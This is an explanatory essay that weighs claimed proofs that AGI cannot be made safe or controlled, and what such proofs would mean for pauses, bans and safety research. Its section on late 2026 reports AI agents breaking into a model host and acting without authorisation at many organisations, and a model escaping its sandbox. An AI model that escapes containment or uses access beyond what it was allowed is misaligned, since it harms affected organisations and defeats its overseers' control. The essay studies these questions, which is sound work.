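# Responses to a proof that AGI cannot be made safe: non-development, pauses, containment and the alternatives

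## What it would mean for AGI safety to be impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than people at all of them. Most plans for building either one assume that making it safe is hard but possible, which nobody has proved. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) pointed out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before trying to solve it, and that AI safety researchers had skipped this step. He concluded that people cannot fully control advanced AI. If he is right, governments, developers and researchers face a different decision from the one most of them are preparing for.

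Work on making AI safe takes two broad approaches. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. Containment means limiting what the system can affect, whatever its goals, for instance by running it in a restricted environment or fitting an off switch. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such measures are at best a temporary answer to superintelligence.

"Control" is harder to define, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature on losing it never explains what it is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), gives a workable definition, in which people have control of a model while they can reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. They can lose that ability without any machine seizing it. *Assessing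 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a passive route, in which people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing the same or because they have come to trust the system's judgement. Permanent loss of control also does not always mean extinction. The outcomes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) vary in severity and include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity. A proof that people cannot keep control of AGI would therefore not, by itself, prove that AGI kills them.

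Nearly every proposal for regulation refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers like it because they can use it to set a numerical threshold. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Very hard and impossible

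People often call a problem impossible when they mean that they are stuck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, noticed that the word had two meanings for him. It could mean mathematically proven to be impossible, given stated axioms, or it could mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he admitted that he had only ever used it in the second sense. A claim in that sense means that someone has not found a solution so far, and a good idea could later overturn it.

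An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can achieve a stated goal under stated assumptions. This is a much stronger claim than that no one has found a method yet, but the kind of method, the goal and the assumptions each limit what the proof rules out. As an example of the first limit, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves like a calculator. Yet reliable calculators exist, as the philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in an essay for a contest on AI risk, because an engineer only has to show that one particular calculator works.

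The choice of system matters just as much. Yampolskiy deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He reasons that a solution for the worst case would also work for the easier ones. That's fair, but a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would leave open whether somebody can control a human-level AGI that doesn't improve itself. He answers that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but this is a prediction about what people will build, which a theorem about control can't prove.

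An impossibility claim also depends on the goal, and so on what "safe" means. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a target set of outcomes, which could be as modest as "humanity is not extinct" or as narrow as "the system does not lie to its operators". They call a system safe only if people know before deployment that its outcomes will fall in the set, so an AGI that merely happened to be harmless would not count. Engineers usually ask for less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". Much of the disagreement about what an impossibility proof would show comes from the difference between "known to be safe" and "acceptably safe".

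### Three readings of "impossible"

The weakest reading is that no one can prove of any AGI, before switching it on, that it will never cause a catastrophe. If a theorem showed this, a law that licensed AGI only on proof of safety could never license one. But an AGI could still be perfectly safe, and there could be strong evidence that it is. People fly on airliners without proof that they will never crash.

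Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to this reading. They argue that provably safe AGI seems impossible and concede that their main argument doesn't cover methods that yield only probabilities. But because human survival is at stake, they want any probabilistic method to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that has one for the systems likely to become AGI. Whether the no-guarantee theorem would change anything therefore depends on who sets the standard of evidence. At present, developers mostly set it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

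A stronger reading is that some of the risk is irreducible. The theorem would then state that however people design, train and oversee an AGI, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at least *r*. Nobody could truthfully promise a risk below *r*, and a regulator whose limit was lower than *r* would have to refuse every application. Safety research could still be worthwhile. If *r* is 5% and today's methods would give 40%, research could lower the risk by up to 35 percentage points. The theorem's practical importance would depend mostly on the size of *r*. A minimum risk of one in a billion would change nobody's plans, while one in ten would make AGI more dangerous than anything a regulator knowingly permits.

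Some of the public debate is already about this floor, though not in those terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI is a throw of dice with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that people can never reduce the risks to precisely zero, but that with the right choices they "can make them very small". Yampolskiy agrees that the risks can't be reduced to zero, but he thinks the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which is not enough when humanity is at risk. The two therefore disagree about how low the floor is and how low is low enough. Amodei's case is weaker than it looks if the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is right, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

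The strongest reading is eventual catastrophe: *any AGI that persists ends, with probability one, in human extinction or permanent loss of control.* No amount of care would then let people live alongside AGI indefinitely. But the theorem does not specify when the catastrophe would happen, and one that typically takes ten thousand years calls for a different response from one that takes ten. The theorem is also compatible with building an AGI, using it for a while and shutting it down for good, although people would have to be sure they could still shut it down.

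Irreducible risk can turn into eventual catastrophe through plain arithmetic. Suppose the floor applies to every year in which AGI exists, and not once to the whole venture. With a constant yearly risk $r$, the chance that a catastrophe has happened by year $t$ is

$$1-(1-r)^t$$

A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century and more than 99% within five centuries. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total stays below 10%, however long AGI persists. Anyone who argues from a small yearly risk to certain catastrophe has to show that the risk can't keep falling, which is harder than showing that it is never zero.

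### What a pause buys

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that ends on a set date or when the parties meet a stated condition. Non-development is a decision never to build a technology. A ban is a legal prohibition, which imposes a pause if it has an expiry date or a condition for lifting it, and non-development otherwise.

Most people who want a halt today want a pause, because they think AGI is *not yet safe*. Eli Lifland (2026) argues for one in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". He expects that to take many years. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI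 companies, is milder and asks the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Its signatories also want an option "to buy time" for security measures and oversight.

In both cases, time is valuable because of what researchers do with it. Let $p(t)$ be the chance of catastrophe from an AGI that developers first switch on after $t$ more years of research. If AGI is not yet safe, $p(t)$ falls towards a level that people can accept, and the dispute is over how fast it falls and what is lost by waiting. If the risk is irreducible, $p(t)$ falls to $r$ and stays there, so a pause helps only until then. If catastrophe is certain in the long run, $p(t)$ is 1 for every $t$, and research might postpone the catastrophe but can't prevent it.

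When AGI is *never safe* in either of these stronger senses, even a long pause only delays the risk. The delay is still valuable, because people live their lives in the meantime and somebody may find a mistake in the proof. But a halt "until AGI is safe" has a condition that can't be met. Either it lasts forever without anyone having decided that it should, or a later government tires of it and lifts it with the risk still at the floor. The choice is between never building AGI and accepting the risk, and it seems better to make that choice openly than to drift into it through a pause.

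Under the no-guarantee reading, unlike the others, whether a halt could ever end depends on how its condition is worded. A halt "until someone proves AGI safe" would be permanent, but a halt until experts have high confidence, as Lifland asks for, could still end.

Safety researchers' work would change as well. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if AGI always remains a gamble, the field should stop asking how to make it safe and try to minimise the risk that anyone ever achieves it. Researchers would have to distinguish work that could lead to AGI from work that could not (the demarcation problem), and then suppress the former. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the demarcation problem has a tidy solution. They add that their argument, which rests on intuitive assumptions, shouldn't discourage anyone from working on alignment now.

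### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed 11 days later. Models kept improving during this time. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an Anthropic model that designed quantum circuits with no human input between attempts, some of them at least ten times as efficient as published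 ones. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

These are all short "not yet safe" measures. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate.

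Both companies have also briefly stated what they would do in the "never safe" case. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. On the last point he adds, in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Altman and Brockman also think that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve.

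Neither promise comes with a test for when it would apply. A proof that safety can't be guaranteed presumably wouldn't change Amodei's mind, since he already accepts that the risk is never zero. A proof that the risk can't be reduced below some high level would contradict him, and so would a proof that catastrophe will eventually happen, unless it were very far off.

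## The impossibility results so far and how much they show

A proof would trigger those promises by Anthropic or OpenAI only if it showed that AGI is very dangerous or that people would lose control of it. Most of the impossibility results published so far are about whether anyone can know in advance what an AI system will do, which is a narrower question. One argument concludes that AGI would certainly be fatal, but it is the furthest from being a proof.

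### Checking every program for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) assumes a best case in which somebody has already defined harm to people exactly, in a programming language. It then considers two programs. The first, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, takes any program $R$ and any input $D$ and reports whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm people, and it must always finish and always be right. The second, $\text{Control}(R, D)$, blocks $R$ if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The paper proves that the first program can't exist, so the second can't either.

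The proof uses a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Turing showed that no program can decide this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The second program would loop forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so either prediction would be wrong.

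A perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, in four steps:

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, $\text{HaltHarm}(T, I)$, that runs $T$ on $I$ and, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
2. Running $T$ on $I$ is an isolated computation and harms nobody. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
3. Give HaltHarm to the harm test. It answers "yes" exactly when $T$ halts on $I$.
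4. The harm test therefore decides the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$, which no program can do. So there is no such test.

Critics of the paper don't dispute the derivation, only the step from "no test works for every program" to "nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe". In their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden trace the core of the derivation to Henry Rice's 1953 proof that no program can decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. They make the same objection as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, but use mathematics as their example instead of a calculator. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which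 applied the halting problem to machine ethics, had already allowed that an algorithm might give the right answer for some inputs. Even Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), grants that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is complicated enough to contain any program. This assumption helps them more than their critics allow, because even for one fixed universal machine, no test can decide for every input whether the machine will halt. Considering one particular AI system instead of all of them therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

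A better reply is that even if a system can run any program, its harmfulness need not depend on what that program does. A code interpreter on a computer with no network connection can run any program, and an engineer can still prove that it will never send an email. The theorem applies only if the AI's harmful behaviour depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. Sevilla and Burden see no need to build such an AI, since engineers could design one "to not execute arbitrary subroutines". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the point but think it puts the burden on engineers. Language models with external memory can already run any program, and nobody has a promising method for building a highly intelligent system that can't.

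The theorem also relies on a strict definition of containment, under which the control program must block every harmful run *and* allow every harmless one. If a regulator is willing to block some harmless programs too, the theorem no longer applies. A cautious checker can approve only the programs it proves harmless, so it will reject some harmless programs but won't approve a harmful one. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, works in roughly this way and is used in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think it is hopeless for superintelligence, because its techniques cover only very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world. They may well be right, but this is an engineering judgement that the theorem doesn't establish.

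A time limit weakens the result further. Whether a program does harm within its first trillion steps is decidable, because a tester can simulate those steps and check, provided that the simulation includes everything that matters. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. The paper illustrates how hard prediction gets with a Turing machine that has only five internal states, far simpler than any AI system, but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts.

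So the theorem shows that no single test works for all AI systems, which is weaker than even the no-guarantee reading, on which nobody can prove *any* AGI safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say that testers could, at best, get the error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so the risk has no minimum above zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, doesn't convey this. Alfonseca and colleagues end the paper more carefully. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps anyway. They doubt that this everyday confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how learning algorithms behave, not on Turing's work on computability.

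### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

A checker that may answer "don't know" escapes the halting problem, as long as nobody minds how often it does so. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that it will sometimes have to answer "don't know" to a question that people can answer. Their theorem is that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. It depends heavily on what they mean by the three words:

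- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, because of testing or both.
- A system is an *AGI* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some non-zero chance of solving it too.

Panigrahy and Sharan use the problem of deciding whether a program always terminates. In the simplest case, the AI system $A$ is deterministic and always finishes. They write a program $G$ that runs $A$ on the question of whether $G$ itself terminates. $G$ then loops forever if $A$ outputs "yes" and stops at once if $A$ outputs anything else.

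Suppose that $A$ is safe. It can't answer yes, because that answer would make itself false. So it answers something else, and $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can use this reasoning as a short proof that $G$ terminates. People can therefore solve a problem that $A$ can't, so $A$ is not an AGI.

The argument depends on trust, because without the assumption that $A$ is safe, people have no proof that $G$ terminates, and $A$ isn't failing at anything they can do. The theorem therefore allows for an AGI that is in fact safe, but not for one that is safe and that people also accept as safe. This does support a version of the no-guarantee reading, since nobody could correctly assume that a system was safe if it could do everything that people can.

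Panigrahy and Sharan rule out several ways to avoid the impossibility result. Retraining $A$ to handle $G$ produces a new system with a new $G$. A time limit doesn't help much either. For any limit of $T$ steps, some program provably fails to halt within $T$ steps, but a safe, trusted, deterministic system must answer "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for nearly $T$ steps. The same difficulty applies to planning, because a running program is a sequence of states, and asking whether it halts is like asking whether a plan can reach its goal.

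They also try a looser kind of safety that only requires $A$ to be calibrated. If $A$ answers "halts" with probability $p$, the true probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of $p$. Even with this generous margin, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but $A$ never gives an answer about it.

The result depends mostly on its definitions, though. "Safe" here refers to whether a system's answers are correct, not whether they cause harm. A trivial mistake about whether a program halts would make a system unsafe, but giving terrorists correct instructions for making a nerve agent would not. The definition of AGI is just as strict, since a single missed problem disqualifies a system. By any ordinary standard, a machine that matched people at nearly everything would still be an AGI if it said "don't know" to one contrived question about itself.

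It isn't clear that a person would pass. Suppose $A$ is a careful mathematician, Alice, and $G$ asks her whether $G$ terminates. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't say yes, although all her colleagues can. Nobody would conclude from this that Alice is dangerous or less intelligent than her colleagues. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they accept that looser notions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice. They also suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might run into questions about themselves. Perhaps they will, but it would not be catastrophic if they occasionally answered "don't know".

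### Predicting a more intelligent system

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want an argument that applies to each highly intelligent system individually, so that the calculator objection doesn't touch it. They reason as follows:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety test for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could run the test on itself. It could then predict with certainty the result of any deliberation that affects whether its behaviour stays within the target set of safe outcomes.
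3. So there can be no such test.

They support the first premise with an intuition and no proof. To know how the reasons for and against something will balance, a system has to weigh them, and once it has done that it has deliberated. They accept that an outside observer who knew everything about a man's brain might predict whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the man couldn't save time by using that method on himself, because the calculation would take far more work than deciding. The second premise relies on the test being simpler than the system, so that the system can run it.

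But a safety test only has to predict that the system's decision will fall within the target set, not which decision it will be. Before it starts searching, a chess program can't establish which move it will make, but it can establish that the move will be legal, because it only considers legal moves. The first premise is plausible if it means that a system can't know exactly what it will decide, but the argument needs the stronger claim that a system can't rule any decision out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a general intelligence won't come with a list of permitted actions, and will deliberate about harming people as it does about everything else. But then the argument is about how people are likely to build AGI, and it no longer follows from the nature of intelligence.

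The requirement that the test be simpler than the system is doubtful as well. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a more complex test might itself be intelligent and so need its own test. But a formal proof about a program can be much longer than the program, and a proof has no behavior to predict.

Their concession about probabilities follows from the first premise. If "with certainty" is changed to "with high probability", the premise is plainly false, because people predict their own decisions all the time, as in the essay's own example of knowing that one won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument supports at most the no-guarantee reading.

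They try to extend it with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. As they state it, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an AGI would then be about as complex as the AGI, and just as much in need of control. But the original theorem, which Yampolskiy (2022) quotes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, is about a regulator "that is maximally both successful and simple". A regulator that is merely good enough doesn't need the same structure as the system it regulates, just as a fence can contain sheep without resembling them.

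### Obedience and safety

Yampolskiy argues that people can't be both fully in control of an advanced AI and fully safe from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
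| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

He argues against explicit control with a paradox about an AI that is ordered to disobey. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so he concludes that it is out of control either way. This does show that no machine can carry out every possible order, but no employee can either. Control in the European Union's sense doesn't require a model to make sense of an order to disobey, and the most important order, "stop", isn't paradoxical.

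Yampolskiy also argues against delegating control to an AI. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would then serve an imaginary, heavily altered humanity at the expense of the one that exists. He argues that if the AI's values differ from people's, people are neither safe nor in control, and if the values are the same, the AI is no use as an adviser. The last step doesn't follow, because a doctor can share all her patient's values and still be useful by knowing more medicine. Still, people who leave every decision to an AI are not in control, however well it treats them. Yampolskiy grants that losing control in this way doesn't necessarily threaten human existence.

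Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and he says each gives up some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He supports this with a sketch of two curves, which he doesn't derive, showing autonomy rising and control falling as the AI becomes more capable. He also allows that a system at the point of balance "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". His proof is therefore about complete certainty, and it supports the no-guarantee reading. He also holds that anything less than complete safety is not enough, but that is a claim about which risks people should accept, which the proof doesn't address.

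Yampolskiy supports his proof with a survey of impossibility results from other fields, and argues that a solution to the control problem would mean that several established theorems are wrong. His first example is control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Some systems have states that no control signal can reach, and others have internal states that nobody can work out from the outside. He remarks that perfect control may be unattainable even for fairly simple systems. This rather weakens his case, because engineers manage plenty of systems they can't control perfectly.

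One argument that he reproduces from another author would hold even if alignment worked. Suppose somebody builds an AGI and proves it safe. Somebody else could copy the program, remove the safety measures and distribute the result so widely that nobody can recall it. Or an independent group might develop an equally capable system without safety measures. The author presents this as a theorem, but it rests on assumptions about security and law, namely that outsiders can get hold of the program and that nobody, including the owners of safe AGIs, can stop the unsafe version. The argument is at least about danger rather than certainty. If the assumptions hold, it is a reason to think that alignment research can't reduce the risk from AGI below a certain level.

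### What machines need and what people need

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has put Landry's reasoning into plainer language, argue directly that AGI would eventually lead to catastrophe. By AGI they mean fully self-sufficient learning machinery, which produces and replaces its own parts without human help. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, is about what such machinery would do to its surroundings over many generations.

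The machinery's parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones. Its hardware and code also change as it learns. Some variants will happen to alter their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of them, and those variants will become more common, whether or not any AI plans it. But machines and people need different surroundings. Chip-making involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, chips compute best when very cold, and the human body can't survive either. The machinery gradually makes the planet suit machines, until people can no longer live on it.

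Ellen argues that even a well-designed AGI could not fully correct this drift. All such control is a feedback loop in which the AGI has to detect a change, model it, simulate its consequences, compare them with what people need and then act. Each step misses something, and the misses compound. Selection, however, works on every physical effect of a part, including those no sensor picks up. Ellen concludes that control always covers less than evolution does, and that the probability of human extinction therefore converges on certainty.

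One critic, who debated this with Ellen online, agreed that the pressure exists but couldn't see why it must overcome every opposing pressure. A machine civilisation might have a firm rule against exploiting the Earth, much as India's Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows. It might also have many safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. Whether this would work depends on how strong the pressure is and how good the safeguards are. The critic thought the argument shows at best that controlling AGI is impractical, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen replied that virtually all the machines would have to show restraint, and that the original safeguards wouldn't fit whatever the machinery later turned into. He added that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

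The critic seems to be right about the logic. Even if evolution acts on more effects than any controller can track, that doesn't determine the outcome. A thermostat tracks none of the air molecules in a room and still keeps the temperature steady. Ellen replies to such examples that people depend on innumerable conditions besides temperature. But to show that extinction is certain, he would need to establish how often harmful variants arise, how often the safeguards miss them, and whether the yearly risk can fall fast enough for the total to stay small. Without these rates, substrate-needs convergence is a fairly plausible account of how AGI could eventually kill everyone. It also doesn't cover an AGI that still needs people to run its mines and factories.

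Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, described what a real impossibility proof would have to show. One version is that an AI can't keep modifying itself over many rounds with goals that are known to stay stable and a low limit on the *total* probability of failure. Proving that would establish irreducible risk for self-modifying AI, but none of these five arguments comes close to doing so.

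### Acting on a proof that may be wrong

Suppose that somebody does publish a serious proof that AGI is very dangerous however people build it, and that experts can't agree on whether it holds. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to use a risk estimate when the argument behind it may be flawed. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $a$ the risk of catastrophe if it is, and $b$ the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is then

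$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

A safety report's estimate of a one-in-a-billion risk assumes that the report is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument for an extremely high risk should instead lower the estimate, and this applies to a proof that AGI cannot be made safe.

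Here is an example with invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that the proof holds. If it does, the risk of catastrophe from building AGI is 95%, and if it doesn't, the risk is 10%. Altogether the risk is

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.355$$

or 35.5%. The government thinks that the proof is probably wrong, and the proof has still more than tripled its estimate of the risk. Even if it gave the proof only a 5% chance, the total would be about 14%.

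The same invented numbers show how little a pause might achieve. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the 10% to 1% but leave the 95% unchanged. The total would fall only to 29.2%, and nearly all of it would come from the chance that the proof is right. However much safety research the government paid for, it could not get the total below 1% unless it was about 99% sure that the proof is wrong. The best research to fund would then be research on the proof. If somebody found a fatal flaw in it, the risk would drop to 10% straight away, and to 1% after the ten years of safety research.

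The 95% in this calculation applies to a proof that AGI is very likely to be catastrophic, so using the calculation for the existing theorems would be a mistake. The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is almost certainly correct, so $s$ is close to 1, but it shows only that no test works for every program. Learning this should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the situation or its calculations. For the theorems based on the halting problem, the theory is 90 years old and the calculations are short. Nearly all the doubt is about the model, specifically whether the theorems' definitions of "safe" and "AGI" match what a government cares about. For substrate-needs convergence, there is doubt about all three.

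Mistakes are fairly common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator in New York State needed around 30 steps, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that the analysis was wrong. That accelerator ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety report.

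Several arguments for the same conclusion are better than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The collider's defenders argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that black holes which didn't evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that observations of dense stars ruled out the dangerous kind anyway. Each argument would still apply if the one before it failed. Most of the impossibility results, by contrast, share a weak point, the gap between certain safety and adequate safety, and two of them also share Turing's construction. More theorems with the same weak point would add very little to the case.

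The 30% is the hardest number to defend. Yampolskiy quotes one researcher who put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, and another writer who gave humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk managers normally have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and can't avoid them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. A government that ignored a disputed proof because nobody could agree on a probability would be acting as if the proof had no chance of being right.

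## Never building AGI: proposals from those who think it cannot be made safe

People who think AGI cannot be made safe have written much more about why than about what to do next. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are an exception. In the last part of their essay, they ask what safety research should look like if AGI will always be a gamble, and complain that hardly anyone has discussed this. They call their treatment superficial and think the subject deserves several books.

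### Research on preventing AGI

They begin by rejecting two arguments for letting development continue. The first is that technology evolves like a natural process, which politicians can't control. They answer that governments have greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons through political will. The second is that progress always carries some risk, which they think is "plainly mad" as a defence of a technology that might end human life. The nuclear example only partly supports their case. People regard non-proliferation as a partial success even though nine states have nuclear weapons, but if a single AGI is enough for a catastrophe, an AGI ban with nine exceptions would fail.

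Safety researchers would then have two tasks, solving the demarcation problem and stopping the spread of whatever research turns out to be dangerous.

How much research is dangerous depends on what intelligence is. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks the ability to solve problems can exist without motives. If so, almost all AI research could continue with little chance of producing an autonomous agent. Active inference, a rival theory, treats intelligence as an extension of how organisms regulate their bodies. On that theory, any system that regulates something comparable might become a superintelligent agent if the regulation were sophisticated enough, so far more research would be suspect. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that people will have to judge research case by case, and want safety researchers to write the guidelines.

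An impossibility proof would partly settle what to ban, because it would have to define the systems it covers. The existing arguments cover different systems. Landry and Ellen's argument is about machinery that maintains itself without people, so a ban based on it would permit a superintelligence that still relied on human miners and factory workers. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's is about any highly intelligent system that deliberates, so a ban based on it would prohibit that superintelligence. A government that banned AGI because of a proof would need to write the proof's definition into the law, or it might ban the wrong systems.

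But a definition of AGI isn't enough to identify the research that leads to it. A method that makes it cheaper to train a model for reading X-rays may make AGI cheaper too. Ellen also counts as AGI any company or economy that automates everything it needs to run and repair itself. Such an AGI could arise without anyone setting out to build it, and a regulator who watched only AI laboratories could miss it.

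For the second task, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a liberal path, on which governments discourage only the most dangerous AI technologies, and a strict path, on which they also ban modestly dangerous research. The strict path isn't necessarily safer, because harsher rules give people more reason to evade them. Even the liberal path would require a lot of regulation, since a personal computer in 2035 may be as powerful as a supercomputer was when they wrote. Governments would have to limit the power of personal computers, monitor what people do with them, or require hardware that refuses to run dangerous AI.

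The hardware option has a loose precedent in biotechnology, where the SecureDNA project aims to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that rent out computing power could screen AI workloads in a similar way. But a laboratory can compare a DNA order with the sequences of known pathogens, and nobody has a comparable list of dangerous AI programs, so screening workloads would need at least a rough answer to the demarcation problem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find none of these options appealing, and they want research on how to control AI while restricting liberty as little as possible.

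They also think a ban would be useless unless all the powerful states agreed to it. They expected public opinion to shift after an alarming but survivable accident, much as it did when Covid arrived, unless AI improved too fast for such an accident to happen. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of roughly this kind, and developers have so far responded with short pauses.

They want alignment research to continue, but they also ask for time and money to study the possibility that AGI is inherently unsafe. This is a sensible hedge. Alignment research is most useful if they are wrong, but knowing how to prevent AGI would be useful either way, because even a world that could eventually build AGI safely would need to stop people from building it too early.

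### Precaution and a search for the disproof

Ellen goes further, arguing that people should never get anywhere near building AGI if nobody can give a sound statistical guarantee that the risk of human extinction stays below some reasonable limit. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which is, very roughly, the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to do very serious harm. He thinks a new technology can break the systems people depend on in many more ways than it can support them.

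This is a stronger basis for non-development than his argument that AGI would make extinction certain, because it requires only that safety is not guaranteed, which his critics find much easier to accept. The principle depends mostly on what counts as "likely enough".

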